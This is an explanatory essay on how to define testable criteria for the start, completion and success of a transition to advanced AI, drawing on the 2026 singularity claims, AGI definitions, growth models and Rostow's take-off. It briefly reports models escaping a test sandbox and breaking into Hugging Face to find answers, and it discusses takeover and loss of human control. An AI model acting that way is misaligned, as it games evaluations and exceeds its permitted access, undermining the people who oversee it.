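# How to define a transition to advanced technology so that its start and its success can be tested

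## Why people disagree about whether a technological transition has begun

A technological transition is a lasting change in how a whole society produces, lives or makes decisions. The usual examples are the agricultural revolution, in which hunter-gatherers took up farming, and the industrial revolution, in which machines and fossil fuels took over much of the work done by muscle, wind and water. Historians named both long after they had begun. Today, claims that another transition is coming or has already begun are mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the disagreement is about what AI systems can do. Much of the rest arises because people use the same word for different conditions, or without stating any condition, as happened with "singularity" in 2026.

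### The singularity claims of 2026

In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point at which the usual equations stop making sense. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann borrowed the word to describe the speed of technological change, which seemed to him to be approaching a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* describes how I. J. Good later wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would rapidly outstrip people, and how Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, predicted in 1993 that within thirty years people would be able to build superhuman machines that could improve themselves.

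In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed the presentation at Google's annual developer conference by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He later explained that, on his interpretation, the word "means the era that we're in" (Semafor, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*). Stronger claims followed in July, after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed on the 21st that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated environment for testing software) during a security evaluation. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test (IBTimes UK, *What Is the Singularity*). Four days after the disclosure, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". He expected it to be "hugely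 positive" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including the breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026).

Musk has made the claim repeatedly, on changing evidence. In January he called 2026 the year of the singularity, after David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote that AI coding tools had let him finish more projects in one holiday than in a decade, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *נקודת האל-חזור* (2026). On 20 November a researcher at the AI company Anthropic said that he and its system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Two days later Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived and again welcomed his readers to the singularity. His post named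 no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions.

The sceptics raised two different objections. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the lack of a definition, writing in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives "has actually defined what they mean". Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people might not notice even a real boundary as they crossed it. Seth argued in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom compared it to falling into a black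 hole, where the traveller crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, while everything around still seems the same as before.

### Same facts, different verdicts

People disagreed partly about the facts. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the Hugging Face breach showed poor network security and had nothing to do with superintelligence, whereas OpenAI described it as the first autonomous attack of its kind. People also disagreed about what counts as the singularity, which complete information about the breach would not settle. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a research and advisory firm, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models had crossed a boundary but that the singularity had not come, because they were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. For Jackson, the singularity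 would also require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, but Altman requires neither. In a blog post of June 2025, "The Gentle Singularity", Altman described a gradual transformation, and on the podcast he said that no single moment stood out as the tipping point, as The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports.

People's conditions for applying the term have surprisingly little in common. Marcus considered the meanings he could find and rejected each one. An article from the University of Sydney argued instead that the term does have a precise meaning, Vinge's, and that today's systems don't meet it.

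| Condition for the singularity | Who uses or proposed it | Verdict on 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person | Good, 1965 | No: by his own count, Marcus finds that AI can do at most two of ten expert-level tasks |
| Machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself over and over | Vinge, 1993 | No: a model's network no longer changes once training ends (University of Sydney) |
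| Technological growth accelerates beyond human control | A common definition | No: people can still switch the systems off (Marcus) |
| People merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces | The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects it around 2045 | No (Marcus) |
| AI transforms society gradually while people stay in control | Altman | Yes |
| The present era, in which AI agents begin to work and speed up science | Hassabis | Yes, at its beginning |

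Marcus's argument is stronger in one respect, because his conditions could turn out to be met or unmet, while Altman's could hardly turn out unmet. On Altman's account, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, each new capability can count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. In the remarks that the press reported, Altman named no observation that would have led him to answer "not yet". But Marcus refutes conditions that Altman and Hassabis never adopted, so he cannot show that their claims are false as they meant them. He does show that they use a dramatic word for a much weaker condition than most readers will assume.

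Vinge's definition is also imprecise. To say that machines exceed human intelligence, one must be able to place both on the same scale, and Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, University of Sydney professors quoted in The Week, hold that there is "no single ladder". AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Self-improvement also comes in degrees, so anyone who adopts the definition has to decide how much is enough. Crowcroft accepts that the point at which AI does most of the work of improving AI is slowly arriving, and adds that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. Bostrom sees "first stirrings" of self-improvement.

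Seth's argument about hindsight rests on a property of exponential curves. If a quantity grows as x(t) = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is its starting value and k its growth rate, then it multiplies by e^(kT) over any period of length T, whatever the date. The curve therefore looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so a feeling in 2026 that everything is suddenly speeding up is weak evidence that 2026 is special. A start can still be dated, because the curve passes any chosen level L above x₀ at exactly one time, t = ln(L/x₀)/k, but somebody has to choose L and justify the choice.

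Bostrom's comparison, which Altman also used in 2025 when he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", has a similar limit. Nobody has defined an event horizon for AI as exactly as physicists define one in space, where a traveller either has or hasn't crossed it, even if the traveller feels nothing.

### A definition by comparison with past revolutions

One way to avoid the word "singularity" is to define the change by its size. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI as AI which "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition requires that AI bring about the transition and that the transition rank with the two largest in history. It does not depend on how a machine works or whether it resembles a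 human mind.

Most people who encountered the definition misread it, according to Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who tried to correct the error in a later note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. Readers thought of the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that, in his experience, usually refers to a far smaller change. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history, so there is no comparable data for one of the definition's two benchmarks.

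Muehlhauser's charts establish the order of magnitude of the change but not its date. In a footnote, he suggests that the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been more or less "locked in" by 1810, although most of it had yet to reach people's lives. He applies the same idea to AI. The organisation saw at least a 10% chance that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036, but did not expect the full impact to show by then. Someone checking that forecast in 2036 could find the six curves unchanged and still not know whether it had failed, because the curves record past effects and the forecast concerns a cause whose effects may come later. Hassabis also compares AI with the industrial revolution, but more loosely. He expects AI to have ten times the impact, according to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis*, and like Altman he does not expect the change to arrive on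 a particular day.

### Started, complete, successful

Much of the confusion clears up once three questions are kept apart. Has the transition started? Is it complete? Has it succeeded?

A family starts moving house in March, when they carry the first boxes to the new flat. The move is complete by June, when everything is in place and they have handed back the old keys. If they moved to shorten a parent's journey to work, and the journey turns out to be longer, the move has failed even though it is complete. The parent may also be getting home an hour earlier while half the boxes are still at the old address. Even the start is open to argument, because the family committed to moving when they signed a lease in January, which corresponds to Muehlhauser's 1810.

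In the singularity dispute, people often answered one of these questions with evidence about another. Marcus objected that the "age of abundance" promised by Musk and others had not come, and that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly rehiring. Both observations are evidence against the claim that a transition is complete or has succeeded, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that one has started, because nobody would expect abundance in the first month. Altman mixed the questions of start and success in the other direction when he announced the singularity and almost immediately called it hugely positive, although a transition could begin in 2026 and end badly.

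### Indicators, thresholds, baselines and vague words

Testing any of the three questions requires an indicator, a threshold and a baseline. An indicator is something measurable that stands in for the change in question, such as the share of the family's belongings at the new address. A threshold is the value at which the answer changes. One box might be enough for "started", and "complete" might require all of them. A baseline is the earlier level with which a measurement is compared. A forty-minute journey is a success if the old one took an hour and a failure if it took twenty minutes.

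The same tools show what is missing from many claims about AI. Telling the Future cites Anthropic's report that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. This indicator is clear enough, and it would show that something has started if the threshold were 50%, but not if it were 95%. Either result applies only to programming at one company unless somebody argues that the company's code is a proxy for society at large. Holz's indicator was the number of projects he finished, and his baseline was ten years of his own work. The comparison is striking for one person, but it is weak grounds for naming a year after the singularity. LeCun chose driving and Musk was impressed by mathematics, but neither said which abilities, or how many, would be enough.

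Thresholds are hard to choose partly because ordinary words are vague. A word is vague when some cases clearly fit it and others clearly don't, with no sharp line between them. The family will at some point have "settled in", but no one could identify the day it happened, even from a complete diary of the year. Philosophers disagree about whether a hidden line exists in such cases. Vagueness is different from ambiguity, where one word has several meanings. "Singularity" is both ambiguous and vague. Good and Kurzweil mean different things by it, and even on Hassabis's meaning alone, no one could say in which month the era began. Choosing one meaning removes the ambiguity, but removing the vagueness also requires a threshold.

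### Forecasts, contracts and safety rules

In conversation a loose word does little harm. It becomes expensive when someone has to act on the verdict.

A forecast cannot be proved wrong if it doesn't define what it predicts. One forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) by 2027, and defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. That is far better than giving only a date, but it is still unclear which jobs count as knowledge work. One reader raised the example of plumbing, which takes a great deal of knowledge but also the ability to climb under a house. If only jobs that need nothing except knowledge count, the reader argued, such jobs may prove easy to automate but also rarer than people think.

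When money is at stake, the exact wording decides who gets paid. IBTimes UK reported that while Altman was declaring the singularity, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year at 11%. These odds don't contradict Altman, because the traders were betting on an announcement about AGI, not on whether the singularity had begun. An announcement is easy to verify, but OpenAI can make or withhold one as it likes. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage instead tied a bet to ten listed tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Their list leaves less room for dispute, but someone still has to judge the screenplay. The same problem arises in any agreement whose terms change once a company "reaches AGI", because whoever decides that it has done so controls the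 agreement. Gizmodo's *'Magic Intelligence in the Sky'* reported in 2023 that at OpenAI, the company's own board would decide.

Safety rules also raise a problem of timing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ABC News that he wanted government to have a narrow power to block the deployment of unsafe technology. To use such a power, officials need a stated condition for "unsafe" that they can observe before the damage is done. If Seth is right that the singularity will be recognisable only in hindsight, regulators need a cruder, earlier indicator. The choice of indicator can determine whether a rule applies. A rule covering any model that escaped from its test environment would have applied to the Hugging Face incident at once, but a rule requiring AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, as Jackson's idea of the singularity does, would not have applied at all on his reading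 of the incident.

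## Four things a definition can measure

A rule about escaped models and a rule about AI that sets its own goals classify the Hugging Face breach in opposite ways because they measure different things. Researchers' more careful definitions of the arrival of advanced AI differ in the same way. They measure what AI systems can do, how the systems affect the economy, how much they speed up research, or whether people can still change the outcome. People who use the same kind of definition argue mostly about where to put the threshold. If they use different kinds, they can disagree about whether advanced AI has arrived even when they agree on every measurement.

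### Capability

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which people, or how much of the work counts as most. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces this single threshold with a scale. An "emerging" system does at least as well as an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so a system that writes English is compared with fluent, literate people. To count as AGI at a given level, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks.

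Morris and colleagues also placed older definitions of AGI on the scale. They put OpenAI's at "exceptional". Two other researchers had claimed that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, and that claim fitted "emerging", three levels lower.

On this account, a system counts once someone has shown that it can do the tasks, even if nobody ever uses it, because law, ethics or public opinion may keep a capable system out of use. Capability is still hard to separate from use. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert because it drew better than most people, but they thought it might be only competent in practice because most users could not write good enough instructions.

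The percentiles settle only part of the definition, because Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks and declined to say what proportion of them a system must pass. They expected the proportion to be very high but below 100%, reasoning that people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Without a list or a pass mark, showing that a system is AGI is much harder than showing that it is not, which takes only one ordinary task that it fails.

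*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. Marcus, who complained in 2026 that nobody had defined the singularity, is a co-author. To measure AGI, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The paper divides cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each domain 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

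Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to favour breadth. The weights don't affect whether a system reaches 100%, because that requires full marks in every domain, but they can change lower scores a good deal. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 44% without any change in its abilities. The score is therefore better as a test of whether a system has reached AGI than as a measure of how far away it is. The pass mark is also strict. A system at 95% with one remaining gap would fail, as would many well-educated adults who can't keep a beat or have forgotten their calculus. Morris and colleagues wanted to allow for such gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues add that their score does not directly predict automation, so even a perfect score would not show whether society had changed.

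In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that doesn't rely on the tests. She suggests watching for a self-sufficient AI population instead of "AGI", a term she thinks almost invites people to water it down. This population would consist of AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots they depend on. If every human died suddenly, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". At first they might make their code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, build data centres and repair the power grid.

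Cotra's definition is only partly about capability. If AI could run a power plant but people still did the job, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. She counts this as an advantage because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that disagrees with her substantively about the future. The definition's obvious weakness is that nobody can run the experiment. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period, with robots everywhere and a few people still doing odd jobs, when no one can tell how replaceable those people are. For safety purposes the threshold may come too late, because AI systems could plausibly take over the world while they still needed people for physical work. In an interview for Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she called it "a pretty late milestone" and thought weaker versions would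 probably be more useful to policymakers. One would measure how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs, a number that could fall gradually and that people could start tracking now.

### Economic effect

Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions takes a historian to apply, so he added more concrete tests. Under one, AI is transformative if it can do the tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour. The fixed year matters because once machines do a task cheaply, employers stop paying people much for it, and its share of wages shrinks. If the test used current wages instead, AI could take over one occupation after another without ever reaching half, because the work people still did would always earn most of the wages.

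The unit is money, but the test still measures what AI can do, so AI could pass it even if no employer had replaced anyone. The main difficulty is that nobody has a list of the world's tasks with a wage for each, and most jobs mix tasks that AI does well with others that it can't do at all.

Machines can also do most of the tasks in a sector and still need people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives the example of farming, where removing modern machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but removing people would cut them by 100%, because the machines would stand idle. She proposes three milestones based on such losses. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce anything at all, which farming has not achieved after two centuries of mechanisation. It reaches parity when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and supremacy when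 removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can only slow a computer down.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) defines transformation by its breadth and extremity. All three of its levels of transformation require "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could undo even if it had the will, knowledge and resources.

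| Level | What AI must have the potential to change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress and well-being themselves | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

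The levels help to sort claims. Someone who says that AI will be "like electricity" is predicting the middle level, which falls well short of Karnofsky's definition. But the levels are loose criteria. "Most important aspects" is not quantified, and a technology qualifies by its potential, so a sceptic can't refute the label by showing that nothing has changed yet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone name one indicator for the middle level, a rise in productivity across the economy. But they point out that such technologies often raise productivity only after many complementary inventions, so the indicator could lag years behind the change.

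Growth rates provide firmer numbers. Writers on explosive growth often set the threshold at about 30% annual growth in world output, roughly ten times the recent rate. At a steady annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's test is whether world output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. By Christiano's standard, a transition is gradual if output doubles over four years and only later doubles within a single year, and abrupt if growth stays near 3% until output doubles in a year. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling begins, because output would also double over any four years of growth that included that year. The test is useful for deciding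 between two predictions about how a transition will unfold. It is of little use for finding the start, because output could grow by 15% a year for decades, an upheaval by any historical standard, without ever doubling in four years or in one.

### Speed of research

The third family concerns AI that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The indicator is how long a given amount of progress takes, compared with how long it would have taken without AI's help.

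The threshold covers a very wide range. Compressing two years into eleven months takes a speed-up of little more than two, while compressing ten years into one month takes a speed-up of 120, and both fit the wording. Anthropic's own threshold, a doubling, lies near the bottom of that range. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that making the term precise is tricky and remains to be done. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, requires only that progress become "very fast". On Cotra's definition, AI research is fully automated if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, a threshold she calls "pretty arbitrary". She estimates that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median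 forecast.

"AI progress" is also hard to measure. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of how quickly developers have cut the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard. The requirement halved about every 16 months in image recognition and every eight months in language models, but every 25 days in the video game Dota. New abilities are even harder to measure. Nobody knows how many months of progress to count for turning GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, which could hold a useful conversation.

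#### Why returns above 1 give acceleration

Because the required speed is so hard to justify, much of the discussion has moved to the clearer question of whether progress would keep accelerating by itself once AI did all the research. That depends on the returns to research effort, r. In Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, r is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

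Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much additional researchers help. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

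g = E^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers doubles, the numerator rises by a factor of 2^λ and growth speeds up. The denominator rises as the software improves, and growth returns to its old rate once A^β has also risen by a factor of 2^λ. This happens when A has risen by a factor of 2^(λ/β). One doubling of labour has therefore produced λ/β doublings of software quality, and this ratio is r.

Now let AI do all the research. If the software needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Labour is then proportional to software quality, E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes:

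g = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

This rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. If r is 1.4, doubling the workforce produces 1.4 further doublings, so the next round begins with a larger increase. If r is 0.7, it produces only 0.7 of a doubling, and the effect fades with each round. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research. This gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, in line with recent rates, progress would be ten times faster after about seventeen months.

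The evidence for these values is thin. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1, where the acceleration would not happen. Computing power was growing quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, by the same arithmetic. Ho and Whitfill themselves call the data and models used so far flawed, and want experiments. None of this makes it likely that r is below 1, but a verdict based on these estimates would be fragile.

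Even a reliable value of r could not serve as a start criterion. The result describes what happens after full automation, and r may have been above 1 for years while people did nearly all the work. A value of 1.01 would also satisfy the condition but produce an acceleration too slight to notice. Chan and colleagues list obstacles that the equation leaves out, including the computing power that experiments need, the supply of data and the months it takes to train a new model.

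Acceleration is also a weaker condition than a singularity. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into about nineteen months, and the equation predicts infinitely good software on a particular date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and shows that growth can be faster than exponential without a singularity. If dA/dt = A · log A, for example, the growth rate rises for ever but A is finite at every moment. (Ord's r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but otherwise differs from it.) A true singularity would require the time between AI generations to shrink towards zero, whereas training a leading model now takes about three months. Ord adds that the standard model counts additional workers as good as a human researcher, not more intelligent ones, so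 it describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence.

### Control

A transition could matter most because people lose the ability to steer it, which none of these measures captures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the decisive date at a point of no return, the day when people who want to reduce the risks from AI can no longer do much about them. Nothing dramatic need happen that day. Muehlhauser's date of 1810 for the industrial revolution is similar.

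A definition can be based on how much influence people still have over the outcome, with the threshold at the point where too little remains. No one knows how to measure that influence. It also depends on which people are meant, since a government might still be able to act when independent researchers no longer could. If events later turn out well, it will be hard to show whether the threshold was ever passed.

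Kokotajlo uses the idea to argue against measuring the arrival of advanced AI by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces, because power can change hands without much change in GDP. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. AI companies use their most advanced systems internally first, and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. A state could also turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. In either case, GDP might still be growing at 3% on the day it became too late to intervene. Rapid growth wouldn't show that people had lost control either, since output could double in four years while they remained fully in charge.

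One argument for using GDP is that statistical offices calculate it by known methods and publish it, so people who disagree about AI can look up the same figure. Nobody publishes a figure for human control. The companies automating research hold the best data on that automation, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report it.

The reply works for someone who has to settle a bet or check an old forecast. It is much weaker for someone who needs a warning, because a quantity can be measured well and still change too late to provide one. Kokotajlo's argument shows that ordinary growth is no evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that GDP is a bad measure of an economic transition, which is what Christiano's test was meant to measure.

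### One threshold, three tests

Toby Ord tries to keep several of these concerns together. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he looks for the point at which AI brings changes to civilisation as a whole, and gives three examples of what would mark it:

- AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers did not intend.
- AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable.
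- AI has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

He deliberately leaves the definition loose by adding "Something like that". He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud and rope themselves together before they enter it, even though none of them will be able to say which step took them into it. The concept is less useful to people already inside the cloud.

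This seems right for planning a career or a research programme, but the three tests are too different to substitute for one another in a verdict. They concern control, the economy and the speed of research, and each is hard to observe for a different reason. The takeover test is about what AI could do under a condition that may not hold. The economic test includes the word "permanently", which cannot be confirmed until decades have passed. The research test depends on the rate of technological progress, which has no agreed unit.

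The date also depends on whether a definition requires only one of the tests to be met or more than one. Ord first offers them as alternatives, but his own forecast, with a median of 2038, is for AI that could take over the world *and* is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Requiring two tests moves the date from when the first is met to when both are, possibly by a long time.

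### The families can come in different orders

Some thresholds have a fixed order. World output cannot double in a year without growing by more than 30%, and a sector cannot reach supremacy before adequacy. Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. These constraints mostly hold within a family or between two closely related definitions. Thresholds from different families could be reached in very different orders.

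| Course of events | What is met early | What may still be unmet |
|---|---|---|
| A company automates its research and keeps the results to itself | Chan and colleagues' acceleration, and perhaps Kokotajlo's point of no return | Growth of 30% a year |
| AI with clear gaps in its abilities spreads through every industry | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level | A score of 100% from Hendrycks and colleagues |
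| A government uses AI surveillance to make its rule permanent | Narrow transformation, and loss of control for most citizens | Nearly every test of capability, growth and research speed |
| Law or public opposition keeps very capable AI out of most jobs | The higher levels of Morris and colleagues, and Karnofsky's wage test | Christiano's doublings, and Cotra's self-sufficiency |

Cotra expects something close to the first row. She thinks AI research might go from adequacy to parity in about two years and to supremacy within another year, with the automation of mines, factories and power plants following later. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take the second row seriously because they think AI could change society as much as electricity did well before it matches people in general ability. They also allow that radical transformation could arrive without either of the lower levels coming first.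 In that case, there would be no productivity boom to serve as an early warning.

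## Dating a start from a change in the growth rate

Any of these measures can be used to define a start, but this requires a rule for turning a series of numbers into a date. Economic historians have tried two rules on the industrial revolution. The start is either the date when an indicator crosses a threshold or the date of a trend break, when the indicator's growth rate changes by more than its usual variation. Researchers now apply both rules to AI, but unlike the historians, they don't know what happened next.

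### Rostow's take-off

In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the economic historian W. W. Rostow called the start of modern growth the take-off. He defined it as a period of about twenty years in which a country raises its investment from around 5% of national income to 10% or more. Rostow also required that at least one large manufacturing industry grow fast and that the country have political and social institutions that keep growth going. He placed the British take-off in the two decades after 1783.

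To see the reason for these percentages, suppose that £3.50 of new buildings and machinery raises yearly output by £1. A country that invests 5% of its income then grows by about 1.4% a year, and one that invests 10% grows by about 2.9%. As Deaver (1970) explains in *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*, the lower growth rate did little more than keep up with population growth for many countries. The higher rate allowed people to get richer.

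The economist Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, collected the long-run figures that existed. Deaver compares them with Rostow's dates.

| Country | Rostow's take-off | Net investment as a share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 4% in 1700–1740, 6.5% in 1770–1800, 10% only in the 1860s |
| Germany | 1850–1873 | 8.4% in the 1850s, 11.6% in the 1870s |
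| Sweden | 1868–1890 | About 5.5% in the 1860s, 10% only in the 1930s |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–1896, 10% only after the Second World War |
| Argentina | From 1935 | Well above 10% for most of 1900–1930 |
| Canada | 1896–1914 | Roughly the rise that Rostow described |

Only Canada fits well. In Britain, investment took about a century to rise from 5% to 10%. If reaching 10% marked the take-off, Britain's would fall in the 1860s, at about the same time as Germany's, although Britain industrialised first. Rostow had allowed for Argentina by saying that countries which needed costly railways might invest more than 5% before take-off. But this means the threshold can't be used to date the start in such countries.

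Kuznets also objected that nobody could tell the stages apart. He wanted each stage to have testable features that, at least in combination, occur in no other stage. Yet Rostow's "preconditions" stage, which precedes the take-off, already included rising investment, new banks and the first modern factories. The historian J. H. van Stuijvenberg found that, by Rostow's criteria, the preconditions in western Europe could have begun in the mid-eighteenth century, around 1600, or as early as the crusades. Kuznets (1963), in *Notes on the Take-Off*, regretted that Rostow had not specified what distinguishes modern growth from the older kind. Rostow's condition about institutions was even vaguer. To test it, Deaver replaced it with government consumption as a share of output, which also rises in a war.

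Kuznets did not think his figures settled the matter, because he had the least data for the decades that mattered most. Rostow later claimed a partial victory in *Reflections on the Debate as of 1990* (2012). He pointed out that Kuznets had come to accept a discontinuity, and that the dates Kuznets gave in 1971 for the beginning of modern growth in eight countries were consistent with the take-off dates. Rostow was hardly a neutral judge, but his dates could be roughly right even if the investment threshold was wrong. For Britain, at least, the threshold can't explain why the date would be right.

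Rostow looked for the change in leading industries, while Kuznets preferred national totals because nobody could show statistically how those industries drove the rest of the economy. The choice can move the start by decades. Suppose modern industry makes up 2% of output and grows by 8% a year, while everything else grows by 0.5%. The whole economy grows by only 0.65% at first and doesn't pass 1% for about 17 years. National growth speeds up because industry's share of output rises, even though neither part of the economy is growing any faster than before.

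A later threshold uses income growth instead of investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *Stages of Economic Growth Revisited* counts a country as taking off once its income per person has grown by an average of at least 1% a year for 25 years. Statisticians can check this easily, but only 25 years after the growth begins. The paper also drops Rostow's word "sustained", because growth that has lasted for 25 years often stops.

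### Estimating a trend break

To find a trend break, an analyst tests whether two straight lines that meet at some date fit a series much better than a single line does. The series does not have to reach any particular level.

Nine yearly readings, starting in year 0, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16. The best-fitting straight line rises by 2 a year, and its squared errors add up to 15.6. Refitting the line with a bend in year 3 reduces that total to 2.2. A bend in year 4 reduces it to zero, and a bend in year 5 gives 2.2 again, so the analyst dates the break to year 4.

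In general, the bent line is

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

where t is time, b is the old growth per year, c is the change in growth and τ is the date of the break. For each candidate date, the analyst chooses a, b and c to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible, then keeps the date with the smallest sum.

Real readings contain noise, so neighbouring dates often fit almost equally well, and the result should be a range of dates. Noise also makes it too easy to find a break. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because the second can continue the first, and a search over many dates will nearly always find one where a bend improves the fit. Analysts therefore penalise the more complicated model. A common score, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), is n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k, where n is the number of readings, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted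 quantities. Analysts choose the model with the lower score. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k·ln n, which is a heavier penalty when there are eight or more readings.

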